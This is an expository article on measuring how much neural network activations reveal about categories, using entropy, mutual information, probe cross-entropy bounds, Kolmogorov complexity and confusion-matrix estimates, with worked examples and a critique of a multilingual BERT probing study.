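# Information-theoretic and compression-based tests for category representation in neural networks

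## The question and the measures

Information-theoretic and compression-based tests measure how much the internal activations of a neural network reveal about a category, such as "noun", "bird" or "correct code". Suppose researchers want to know whether a middle layer of an image classifier encodes "bird". They run ten thousand photographs through the network and store the layer's activations for each one as a vector of, say, 2,048 numbers. This vector is the photograph's *representation* at that layer, $R$. (In a language model, every token has its own vector, so the researchers must also choose a position in the text.) Human annotators record whether they see a bird in each photograph. Their answer is the *category label*, $Y$, which has $K$ possible values, here two.

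The standard way to connect the two columns is a *probe*, a classifier that researchers train to predict $Y$ from $R$ while the network stays frozen. A probe that is right on 90% of photographs outside its training set may not show that the layer holds information about birds. If only one photograph in ten shows a bird, a probe that always answers "no bird" also scores 90%, and it has learned nothing from the activations. Measurements in bits are easier to interpret. One family of tests measures how many bits the activations carry about the label, and another measures how short a code for the labels becomes for someone who already has the activations. Both use the same few quantities.

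### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

The *entropy* of the label is the average number of bits it takes to state the label to someone who knows nothing else about the input:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The entropy of a category label is largest when all $K$ categories are equally common, where it equals $\log_2 K$. The notation $h(p)$ means the entropy of a label with two values, one of which has probability $p$. If half of all inputs are birds, the entropy of the label "bird or not" is $h(0.5) = 1$ bit, and if one in ten is a bird, it is $h(0.1) = 0.47$ bits.

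*Conditional entropy* is what remains for a reader who knows the representation and also knows the true probability $p(y\mid r)$ of each label given each vector:

$$H(Y\mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y\mid R)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that the representation removes:

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid R).$$

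It is never negative, it cannot exceed $H(Y)$, and it is zero exactly when $Y$ and $R$ are statistically independent.

Now let birds make up half of all inputs, and let $R$ be the output of a single unit that fires on 90% of birds and on 10% of everything else. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces the same arrangement with a noisy disk drive that transmits each bit correctly with probability $1-f$ and wrongly with probability $f$. The name for it is a binary symmetric channel, and here $f = 0.1$. The unit fires on half of the inputs overall. When it fires, the input is a bird with probability 0.9, and when it stays silent, with probability 0.1. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

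$$h(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the unit carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of a possible 1. That looks low beside an accuracy of 90%. The reason is that a reader who goes by the unit still has to learn which tenth of its verdicts are wrong, and picking those out costs almost half a bit per input.

The base rate also matters. If the firing rates stay the same but only one input in ten is a bird, the label's entropy falls to 0.47 bits, of which the unit provides 0.21. When the unit fires, bird and non-bird are equally likely; when it is silent, the chance of a bird drops from 10% to about 1.2%. The unit is therefore informative, but no rule for guessing from it is right more than 90% of the time, which is the accuracy of always guessing "no bird".

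Mutual information also does not show whether a unit fires more or less often for the category. A unit that fired on 10% of birds and 90% of non-birds would carry the same 0.53 bits.

In practice nobody knows $p(y\mid r)$ for a vector of 2,048 numbers. A probe supplies a guess, $q(y\mid r)$, and the *cross-entropy* is the average number of bits it takes to state the label using that guess:

$$H_q(Y\mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y\mid R)\right].$$

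The excess over the conditional entropy is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) between the true probabilities and the guessed ones. For two distributions over the same values the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Take the balanced example again, with a probe that reads the unit correctly but is overconfident: it gives "bird" probability 0.99 when the unit fires and 0.01 when it doesn't. Its accuracy is still 90%. Its cross-entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.99 - 0.1\log_2 0.01 = 0.68$ bits, which is 0.21 more than the conditional entropy, and the whole of that 0.21 is the penalty for being too sure of itself.

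The same divergence gives a second formula for mutual information, as the distance between the actual joint distribution of labels and vectors and the one they would have if they were unrelated:

$$I(Y;R) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y,r)\,\|\,p(y)\,p(r)\big).$$

This version is symmetric in the label $Y$ and the representation $R$, so each carries the same amount of information about the other.

### Why a probability model is also a code

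Bits here are both a unit of measurement and literal binary digits. A probability model for labels defines a code that writes the labels as 0s and 1s, and a label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

When labels are sent one after another, the receiver can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. Under this rule, a codeword of length $\ell$ uses up every bit string that starts with it, a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the total, and the fractions for all the codewords cannot add up to more than 1. A short codeword for one label therefore forces longer ones on the others. If $q$ is a probability distribution over the labels and each label $y$ gets a codeword of length $-\log_2 q(y)$, the fractions add up to exactly 1. For instance, four categories with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 get the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the average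 length is 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy. Conversely, any code whose fractions add up to 1 implies a probability $2^{-\ell}$ for each label.

A label with probability 0.9 has an ideal code length of 0.15 bits, but a codeword must be a whole number of bits. Real coders therefore encode long runs of labels together and come within a couple of bits of the ideal total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classical result that the average code length for samples from a source cannot be lower than the source's entropy.

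For a thousand balanced photographs, the labels take 1,000 bits to send to a receiver who doesn't have the unit's output. If the receiver already has the output for each photograph, they take about 469 bits with the correct probabilities and about 677 with the overconfident probe. These totals are *codelengths*. Dividing a codelength by the number of labels gives a cross-entropy, so a probe's usual training loss is already a codelength per label. The correct probabilities save 531 bits, which is a thousand times the mutual information between the unit's output and the label. These totals leave out the bits needed to give the receiver the probabilities. A *description length* is a codelength that includes the bits needed to convey the model that predicts the labels, and any practical code needs a way to account for those bits.

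### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source, an assumed process that produces labels at random, and not of a particular list of labels. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the example of a source that can emit only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are.

*Kolmogorov complexity* fills the gap by measuring a single string. Fix a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt:

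$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

$K$ followed by brackets denotes complexity, while $K$ alone denotes the number of categories. The conditional complexity $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input.

For the bird question, $K(Y\mid R)$ is the length of the shortest program that reads all ten thousand activation vectors and prints all ten thousand labels. If a threshold on one unit separated birds from everything else, the program would be very short, because it would only need to compare that unit with the threshold and print the result for each vector. If the threshold got a tenth of the labels wrong in no particular pattern, the program would also need a list of the exceptions. Specifying a thousand exceptions among ten thousand places takes about 4,700 bits, which is the $h(0.1)$ per label of the worked example. If the labels were balanced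 and unrelated to the activations, the program would typically have to contain the full list of labels, which takes about 10,000 bits. A short program can print some lists of labels without using the activations, such as a strict alternation of bird and non-bird, so $K(Y\mid R)$ should be compared with $K(Y)$.

Lists that simple are rare. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard counting argument. There are too few short programs for every string to have one, so at least a fraction $1-2^{-c}$ of all $n$-bit strings have complexity $n-c$ or more. With $c = 10$, at most about one in a thousand lists of binary labels can be compressed by more than ten bits.

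Complexity and entropy agree, on average, when the source is simple. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that if a program can compute the source's probabilities, it can also compute the code built on them. The shortest program for a string is therefore no longer than the string's codeword plus a fixed-length description of the code. Complexity and entropy diverge when the source itself is complicated. For example, a source that always emits the same patternless string of $n$ bits has zero entropy, but the string has complexity of about $n$ or more.

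The first of two problems is that $K$ depends on the computer. Changing from one universal machine to another changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, because the new machine can run programs for the old one through an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on $x$. This constant hardly matters for a million labels, but for fifty it can be much larger than the complexity being measured. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, makes a similar objection to a popular way of estimating the complexity of very short strings. The values are below about 20 bits, and he estimates that the constant the method ignores is much larger than 100 bits.

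The second problem is more serious, because no program computes $K$. Running all programs, shortest first, until one prints $x$ does not work, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them in advance (Turing's halting problem). *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) shows that no other method works either, using a version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number not definable in under twenty words" defines that number in under twenty words. Suppose a program for $K$ existed. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least $m$. This program needs only a fixed part plus the digits of $m$, which take about $\log_2 m$ bits. For large $m$ it is therefore far shorter than $m$ bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter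 than $m$ bits can print, which is a contradiction.

Vitányi describes a way to approximate $K$ from above, which is to run every program up to a suitable length for $t$ steps, record the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far, and repeat with larger $t$. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but no procedure can determine in general when it has done so. $K$ cannot be approximated from below in a similar way, because no unbounded computable function stays below $K$ everywhere.

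Exhibiting a short program that turns activations into labels proves that $K(Y\mid R)$ is small, but failing to find one proves nothing about $K(Y\mid R)$, because a short program may exist that nobody has thought of. Subtracting one upper bound from another is also risky, because the difference can be too high or too low. If the labels behave like independent fair coin flips, $K(Y)$ is almost certainly within a few bits of the number of labels, by the counting argument, so almost all the uncertainty is in the conditional term.

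### Three senses of "represents"

Finzi and colleagues start from the observation that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's quantities both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose the bird labels were replaced with the output of a strong pseudorandom generator. $K(Y)$ would be small, because the generator's code and seed are enough to reproduce the labels, but to any reader with a realistic time limit and no seed, the labels would look like coin flips. Whether such structure is "there" depends on what we mean by the word, as does whether a layer "represents" birds. Machine-learning researchers call $R$ a representation before asking what it represents, so the name is not evidence that it represents birds.

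In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the term "representation", and sort the uses into three levels.

At the first level, a state represents something if it carries information about it, meaning that the two are statistically dependent and not by coincidence. This standard is very permissive, since it implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement and that any non-constant function of an image represents the image. $I(Y;R)$ measures this dependence, and the drop from $K(Y)$ to $K(Y\mid R)$ is its counterpart for a single data set. The standard also cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field. The wearer reaches to the wrong side of things, but their visual system carries as much information about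 where the things are as anyone else's. Similarly, the unit that fires on everything except birds carries 0.53 bits whether the rest of the network treats its firing as evidence for or against a bird.

The second level requires the information to be usable. The retina's output carries the identity of the objects in view, since everything the brain knows about them by sight came through it, but a linear classifier applied to that output can't recover the identity. Later stages of the visual system reformat the signal so that a linear classifier can. Measures for this level therefore have to restrict the predictor. Usable information does this explicitly, by specifying the set of allowed predictors, and a probe's accuracy does it implicitly, through the choice of probe. Description length also fits this level because it increases with the predictor's complexity. All of these measures depend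 on the researcher's assumption about which predictors are relevant. Baker and colleagues note that people often use linear decoders to approximate what the next layer or brain area could decode, and that this may be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. If a linear probe fails to find "bird", the information may therefore be absent or present in another format.

Baker and colleagues also place usefulness, meaning relevance to the system's goals, at this level, but the measures in bits don't assess it. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a perfectly decodable way even though the rat needs only the route to the food, and a test for "texture" would still come out positive.

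The third level is use, which means the state must affect what the system does downstream. No number computed from pairs of activations and labels can establish this. If a copy of the bird unit with no outgoing connections were added to the network, it would carry the same 0.53 bits and be as easy to read as the original, but it would affect nothing. Evidence of use comes from causal tests, in which researchers alter the state and observe the output. The standard example from neuroscience is an area of the visual cortex called MT, where stimulation changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving.

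Baker and colleagues explicitly reject ranking the three levels with real representation at the top, and the frog is a good example in their favor. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and drives its strike at prey. They still disagree about whether this tectal activity stands for "frog food" or for "small moving object". So we can have evidence that a state is used without knowing which category it represents, and that is the question a test of $Y$ against $R$ is meant to address.

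Others set a single, stricter standard. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that part of a model represents a concept only if it activates together with instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Measures in bits test at most the first condition. Either convention works as long as the claim matches the test. An informal poll offers weak evidence that some researchers see a gap between how they think about representation and what they publish. When Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their conference poster in 2024, some said they think about representation as use but publish on usability, and none reported publishing at a higher level than they think.

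### The label comes from people

All of these quantities take $Y$ as given, and $Y$ is a column of human judgements.

Annotators' mistakes limit the score a layer can reach. Suppose a layer separates birds from non-birds perfectly, but the annotators mislabel 5% of the photographs at random. Knowing what every photograph shows doesn't reveal which labels are wrong, so $H(Y\mid R)$ cannot fall below $h(0.05) = 0.29$ bits, and the layer scores at most 0.71 bits out of 1.

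A deeper question is what the label picks out. Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension (the things it applies to) from its meaning (roughly, what it takes to be one of those things and what follows from being one). In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) points out that researchers who look for concepts in networks usually specify them by sets of examples, and that a set of examples fits more than one meaning. He suggests that a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. If the shiny tubes in the data set are exactly the aeroplanes, the two concepts produce the same labels, so $I(Y;R)$, $K(Y\mid R)$ and every probe give the same result for both. Distinguishing them requires images to which only one of the two concepts applies, which is partly why Räz recommends synthetic data sets.

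A low score needs equally careful interpretation. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and he concludes from the evidence that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A layer could sort animals by a texture that no language has a word for and use the result to classify them well. Its score for "bird" might be close to zero, which would be correct for that category but wouldn't show how the layer does divide up the animals.

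## Estimating mutual information from a classifier's loss

Since the true probabilities $p(y\mid r)$ are unknown, researchers estimate a lower bound on $I(Y;R)$. They train a probe, measure its cross-entropy on held-out inputs, and subtract the result from the entropy of the label. This is the most common way to measure, in bits, how much information a layer contains about a category.

### The procedure

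1. Fix the category and its base rate, which sets the maximum score, $H(Y)$. Researchers who collect equal numbers of bird and non-bird photographs for convenience get an answer for a world that is half birds.

2. Choose the layer and the position. This choice can decide the result. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, asked whether vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each) record which features belong to the same object. By their estimate, the single vector that summarises the image holds less than half of this information, while the patch vectors taken together hold nearly all of it.

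3. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and keep near-duplicates together. If a photographer took ten frames of one heron on one post, all ten must go into the same set. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise the post, and the test will credit the layer with information about birds.

4. Train the probe to minimise cross-entropy, and use the validation set to choose its size, its regularisation and when to stop. The choice should go by validation cross-entropy, because a probe's accuracy can hold steady while its probabilities get worse.

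5. Measure the average cross-entropy on the test set and convert it to bits. Most software uses natural logarithms and so gives the loss in *nats*. One nat is 1.44 bits.

6. Subtract the cross-entropy from $H(Y)$. Huang and colleagues also divide the difference by the entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty that the representation removes and makes data sets with different base rates easier to compare.

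Sometimes the category is a set of yes-or-no labels, such as which of a dozen objects appear in an image. Training a separate probe for each label and adding up the losses ignores the dependencies between labels, so it overstates the remaining uncertainty. Huang and colleagues instead give each label's probe the true values of the labels before it in the list as extra inputs, so that the losses add up to a proper cross-entropy for the whole set.

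### Why the result is a lower bound

The bound rests on the fact that the cross-entropy of any probe $q$ is the conditional entropy plus an average KL divergence:

$$H_q(Y\mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y\mid R)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y\mid R)}{q(Y\mid R)}\right].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, because $\ln u \le u-1$ for every positive $u$. Put $u = q(y)/p(y)$ and sum over the labels that have positive probability:

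$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_y \big(q(y)-p(y)\big) \le 0.$$

The last step holds because the $p(y)$ add up to 1 and the $q(y)$ to at most 1. So the cross-entropy is at least $H(Y\mid R)$, and therefore

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid R).$$

The two sides of the inequality differ by the average KL divergence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this inequality to argue for how language models should be probed, and Huang and colleagues prove it again for their own measure.

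The inequality holds for any probe, whether linear or deep, well trained or badly trained. The proof requires the probe to be fixed before its loss is averaged over the whole population of inputs. The average loss on a test set estimates this population average. Training loss is not a valid substitute, because a large enough probe can memorise ten thousand photographs with random labels and reach a training loss near zero, which would make it look as if there were a full bit of information where there is none.

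### Base rates and calibration

Suppose the category is balanced, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and the test loss is 0.30 nats, or 0.43 bits. The representation then carries at least $1 - 0.43 = 0.57$ bits about the label.

If only 5% of inputs belong to the category, the mutual information can be at most $h(0.05) = 0.29$ bits. A probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, and if it gives the category a probability of 5% on every input, its cross-entropy is 0.29 bits and the estimate is zero. The loss of 0.30 nats (0.43 bits) that seemed good for the balanced category would here be worse than ignoring the activations.

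A unit can carry information about a category even when guesses based on it are no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The bird unit carried 0.21 bits at a base rate of 10%, although no rule for guessing from it beat always answering "no bird".

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the probe is. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time on a balanced category. If it always assigns its answer a probability of 95%, it is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Its cross-entropy is then 0.29 bits, so the layer carries at least 0.71 bits of information about the category. If the probe instead always assigns 99.99%, each wrong answer adds a loss of $-\log_2 0.0001 = 13.3$ bits, and the average loss rises to 0.66 bits. The lower bound on the information falls to 0.34 bits, although the layer and the probe's answers haven't changed.

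The missing 0.37 bits are easy to recover, because the answers alone guarantee more than the overconfident probabilities do. *Fano's inequality* bounds the remaining uncertainty using nothing but the error rate $e$ and the number of categories $K$:

$$H(Y\mid R) \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1).$$

*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) gives a short proof that splits the uncertainty left after the probe's guess into two parts. Learning whether the guess was wrong takes at most $h(e)$ bits on average, where $e$ is the error rate. If it was wrong, identifying the correct label among the other $K-1$ takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ more bits, which are needed only a fraction $e$ of the time. With two categories the second term is zero, so a 95% accurate probe on a balanced category guarantees 0.71 bits of mutual information, whatever confidence it states. At the same accuracy, the guarantee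 for the category with a 5% base rate is zero.

If a probe has high accuracy but yields disappointingly few bits, its confidence is therefore the first thing to suspect. A common fix is to divide the probe's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, with the constant chosen to minimise loss on the validation set, without using the test set. This leaves the probe's predicted categories unchanged and usually raises the bound.

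### Sampling error, negative estimates and low values

The inequality holds exactly for the population, but the test loss is an average over a finite sample. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of the number of test inputs. For the calibrated probe, a right answer has a loss of 0.07 bits and a wrong one 4.3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.93 bits. With 1,000 test inputs the standard error is 0.03, so a careful claim would be "at least 0.65 bits", two standard errors below the estimate. The overconfident probe has a standard error of 0.09, three times as large, because a few dozen high-loss mistakes make up almost all of its loss.

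This calculation assumes that the test inputs are independent. Words from the same sentence or photographs from the same afternoon are not, and treating them as independent makes the error look too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole documents or photo sessions and measure how much the estimate varies. Training the probe several times from different starting points also helps, because the trained probe depends partly on chance.

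$H(Y)$ is also estimated from a sample. Pimentel and colleagues compute it by putting the observed frequencies into the entropy formula, which tends to underestimate it when the sample is small compared with the number of possible values. The error is negligible for sixteen parts of speech and tens of thousands of words. It would matter for a category with thousands of values, though it would at least lower the estimated information rather than raise it.

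Estimates are sometimes negative, although mutual information can't be. This happens when the probe predicts the labels worse than their base rates do. Overconfidence alone can cause it. If the 95% accurate probe assigned 99.99999% probability to each of its predictions, its loss would be 1.16 bits and the estimate would be −0.16. Other causes are a small training set that the probe has memorised, or a category that is more common in the training set than in the test set. Researchers may report the bound as zero, which is correct but uninformative. The raw figure is worth keeping because it shows that the probe failed, and because rounding negative values up to zero before averaging over several runs would bias the average upward.

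A low estimate doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the estimate is only a lower bound. Suppose two units each fire on half of the inputs, independently, and an input is a bird exactly when both fire or neither does. Together they determine the label, so the representation carries 1 bit of information about it. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and no choice of weights brings its loss below 1 bit, so the estimate is zero. A probe that can multiply the two activations, after shifting them so that firing is positive and not firing is negative, recovers the full bit.

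Huang and colleagues tried linear, quadratic, deep and attention-based probes on the summary vectors that real networks produce for images. Most of the information they could recover about which features go together was quadratic, meaning it lay in products of pairs of activations. They conclude that the summary vector encodes less than half of this information, but probes give only a lower bound, so strictly their results show only that the probes they tried recover less than half. Their conclusion is more plausible because several quite different kinds of probe fell short, but a better probe could still overturn it.

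### Which probe to use

Before 2020, researchers who probed language models generally preferred simple probes. They worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, so that its success would reveal little about the representation. Pimentel and colleagues argued that this preference is a mistake when the aim is to estimate mutual information. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the gap between the bound and the true value is a KL divergence, which is smallest for the probe with the lowest loss. They therefore recommended using the best-performing probe available, whatever its size. On this view, there is also no difference between a probe that "learned the task" and a representation that encodes the answer, since a probe can only predict the label from a representation if the two are statistically related.

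The argument is valid, but it does not fully support the claim by Pimentel and colleagues that bigger probes are better. The proof supports choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new data, which may well be a small one when there are only a few thousand labelled examples. Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a language model's vectors for a sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so anyone who accepts the argument must also accept that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language rather than about the model.

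Their own response was to compare the representation with a reduced version of itself. A *control function* $c$ removes part of a representation, and the *gain* is the information that disappears along with that part:

$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y\mid c(R)) - H(Y\mid R).$$

The word "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love", and a language model gives it a different vector in each sentence. A control function can discard the sentence and keep only which word it is. The gain then measures how much the context adds to what the word alone predicts about the label. Because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, it can't contain anything about the label that $R$ lacks, so the true gain is never negative. It equals the information that $R$ provides about the label beyond what $c(R)$ provides.

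To estimate the gain, researchers train one probe on $R$ and another on $c(R)$, and subtract the first cross-entropy from the second. Unfortunately, this loses the guarantee. Each cross-entropy is too high by its own KL divergence, and the difference between two overestimates can be wrong in either direction:

$$G = \big[H_{q_2}(Y\mid c(R)) - H_{q_1}(Y\mid R)\big] + D_1 - D_2,$$

where $D_1$ is the average divergence for the probe on the full representation and $D_2$ the one for the probe on the control. If the control probe is poor, the estimated gain is too large. If the main probe is poor, it is too small and may be negative. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they have no remedy. Huang and colleagues face it too when they subtract the information about features from the information about objects, in order to isolate what the representation adds about which features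 go together.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends using a randomised control, rather than cross-entropy, to choose probes. It argues that randomising the labels, as control tasks do, is equivalent to randomising the representations.

### The eleven-language study

Pimentel and colleagues measured the gain for the multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used sentences in eleven languages that linguists had annotated for grammar. They tested two categories, a word's part of speech and its dependency label. The dependency label is the word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, to the word it depends on. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both words.

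They used two kinds of word vector as control functions, neither of which depends on the surrounding sentence. fastText vectors come from a separate system that learns one vector per word from large amounts of text. One-hot vectors only identify the word, so the probe has to learn everything else from the annotated sentences. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer networks with randomly chosen sizes and settings, selected the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and reported its test cross-entropy.

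On average, BERT's vectors removed 88% of the uncertainty about the part of speech and 80% of that about the dependency label. Most of that information was available without any context. The table gives the estimated gains in bits.

| Language | Training words | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText | Dependency label, over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
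| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
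| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

(The training words are those for the part of speech; the sets for dependency labels are slightly smaller.)

BERT provided more information than fastText about part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It provided more about dependency labels in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the label's entropy, in English (0.55 of 4.48 bits). That gain is about 16% of the 3.48 bits that fastText provided in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part of speech is a poor test of whether a model has learned grammar, since most words have the same part of speech wherever they appear.

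That conclusion is reasonable, but the estimated gains are uncertain. Six of them are negative, which a true gain cannot be, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. They give no margins of error, and one of the five positive results, for Marathi, is based on 412 test words.

Comparing the two controls shows how large the errors can be. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, and the fastText vector is a function of the word, so the one-hot vector carries at least as much information about the label. The true gain over one-hot vectors therefore can't exceed the true gain over fastText. Yet the measured gain over one-hot vectors is larger in every language, for both categories. In Tamil, the part-of-speech probe had a loss of 1.57 bits on one-hot vectors and 0.47 on fastText, so the one-hot loss was at least 1.1 bits above the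 minimum possible. This happened because there were only 6,329 training words. Many test words never appeared in training, and a probe given only the identity of an unfamiliar word has to guess. So the gain of 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors in Tamil mostly reflects the control probe's poor performance.

The numbers come from a 2018 model and are weak evidence about current ones. But anyone who compares a new model's vectors with a baseline can make the same mistake by putting less work into the baseline's probe.

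### Bits from a confusion matrix

Some recent work computes information from answers instead of from a loss. A *confusion matrix* counts how often a reader gives answer $\hat{y}$ when the true label is $y$. If the label and the answer have joint frequencies $p(y,\hat{y})$, the information between them is

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = \sum_{y,\hat{y}} p(y,\hat{y})\log_2\frac{p(y,\hat{y})}{p(y)\,p(\hat{y})}.$$

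This is another lower bound on $I(Y;R)$ when the answer depends on the label only through the representation. It doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so overconfidence can't lower it, and unlike Fano's inequality it depends on *which* mistakes the classifier makes.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether a 32-billion-parameter language model can tell how researchers have changed its activations. They chose nine concepts, including cats, fear, truth and programming, and for each one found a direction in activation space that pushes the model towards talking about it. They added one of these directions to the middle layers while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model which concept from a numbered list they had injected. They read the answer from a late layer by applying the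 model's output step to that layer's activations, and reshuffled the list to cancel any preference for particular numbers. The category label is the injected concept, and since the nine concepts are equally common, its entropy is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits.

The matrix gave 0.61 bits with a plain prompt and 1.05 bits when the prompt included a text explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, which slightly overstates the method's performance because the highest of 24 noisy results is usually an overestimate.

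The per-concept results for the 1.05-bit prompt show why one might prefer bits to accuracy. The model picked the right concept with probability 99.7% for programming and 95.6% for truth, but under 1% for cats and bread, and the average over the nine concepts is about 30%. From that accuracy alone, Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.18 bits. Most of the remaining information is in the pattern of mistakes. For instance, the model answered "death" more often when the researchers injected fear than when they injected death, so even this wrong answer is evidence about what they injected. Judging whether the model *identifies* the concepts therefore requires the accuracies as well as the bits.

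Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take the result as evidence that injection does more than add noise, and it is good evidence of this. They accept that it may show only that traces of the injected direction persist into the later layers, not that the model recognises them. The calculation also drops the answer "no injection" and rescales the probabilities of the remaining answers. The 1.05 bits therefore measure how much the model's answer reveals about the injected concept when the model has to name one, and don't reflect how often it would have answered that there was no injection.

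When such a matrix is built from counts, chance unevenness in its cells also inflates the estimate of mutual information, especially in small samples. With $N$ trials and $K$ categories, the average inflation is roughly $(K-1)^2/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, provided the expected count in every cell is reasonably large. For nine categories and 500 trials, that is about 0.09 bits. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the mutual information gives a direct estimate of this inflation.

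### Checking that a representation determines a concept

The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid R)$ is also useful by itself, for checking that a representation leaves almost no uncertainty about a concept. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Concept Component Analysis* because their theory of how language models encode concepts assumes that the text nearly determines each concept. They tested 27 contrasts between words, such as verb and past tense, male and female, or English and French, most with 50 word pairs. For each contrast, they trained a logistic regression on 70% of the data, over three random splits, and measured how uncertain its predictions were. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the uncertainty was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits in the 70-million-parameter version and mostly below 0.15 bits in the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter versions. Liu and colleagues conclude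 that their assumption holds well in the larger models.

They computed the entropy of the probe's own predictions, which never compares those predictions with the true labels. For the probe that is right 95% of the time and always claims 99.99%, this entropy is about 0.0015 bits, while its cross-entropy is 0.66 and the remaining uncertainty given its answers alone is at most 0.29. Overconfidence therefore makes this estimate of uncertainty too low, whereas it makes a cross-entropy estimate too high. Overconfidence is also likely here. Fifty word pairs are a hundred words, of which about seventy go into training, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 2,048 activations per word. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training words perfectly, whatever the labels, and its confidence then depends largely on the regularisation. Some of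 the fall in entropy from the small model to the large ones could come from the longer vectors alone. Computing the cross-entropy on the held-out 30% would have needed no further training and would have given an actual upper bound on $H(Y\mid R)$, apart from sampling error.

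## Estimating mutual information without a classifier, and where the estimates fail

The classifier bound is only as tight as the best probe trained so far, and it needs a fixed list of labels. Several other methods estimate mutual information from a sample of pairs without training a classifier. Some of them also work when the second variable is the whole input, $X$, rather than a category. Their designers mostly tested them on far fewer dimensions than the thousands in a typical layer, and several return a plausible number even when they fail.

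### Binning

The simplest method divides the range of each activation into bins, so that every activation vector falls into one of a finite number of cells. Researchers count how many inputs with each label fall into each cell, then compute mutual information from the counts using the formula for a confusion matrix, with cells in place of the classifier's answers.

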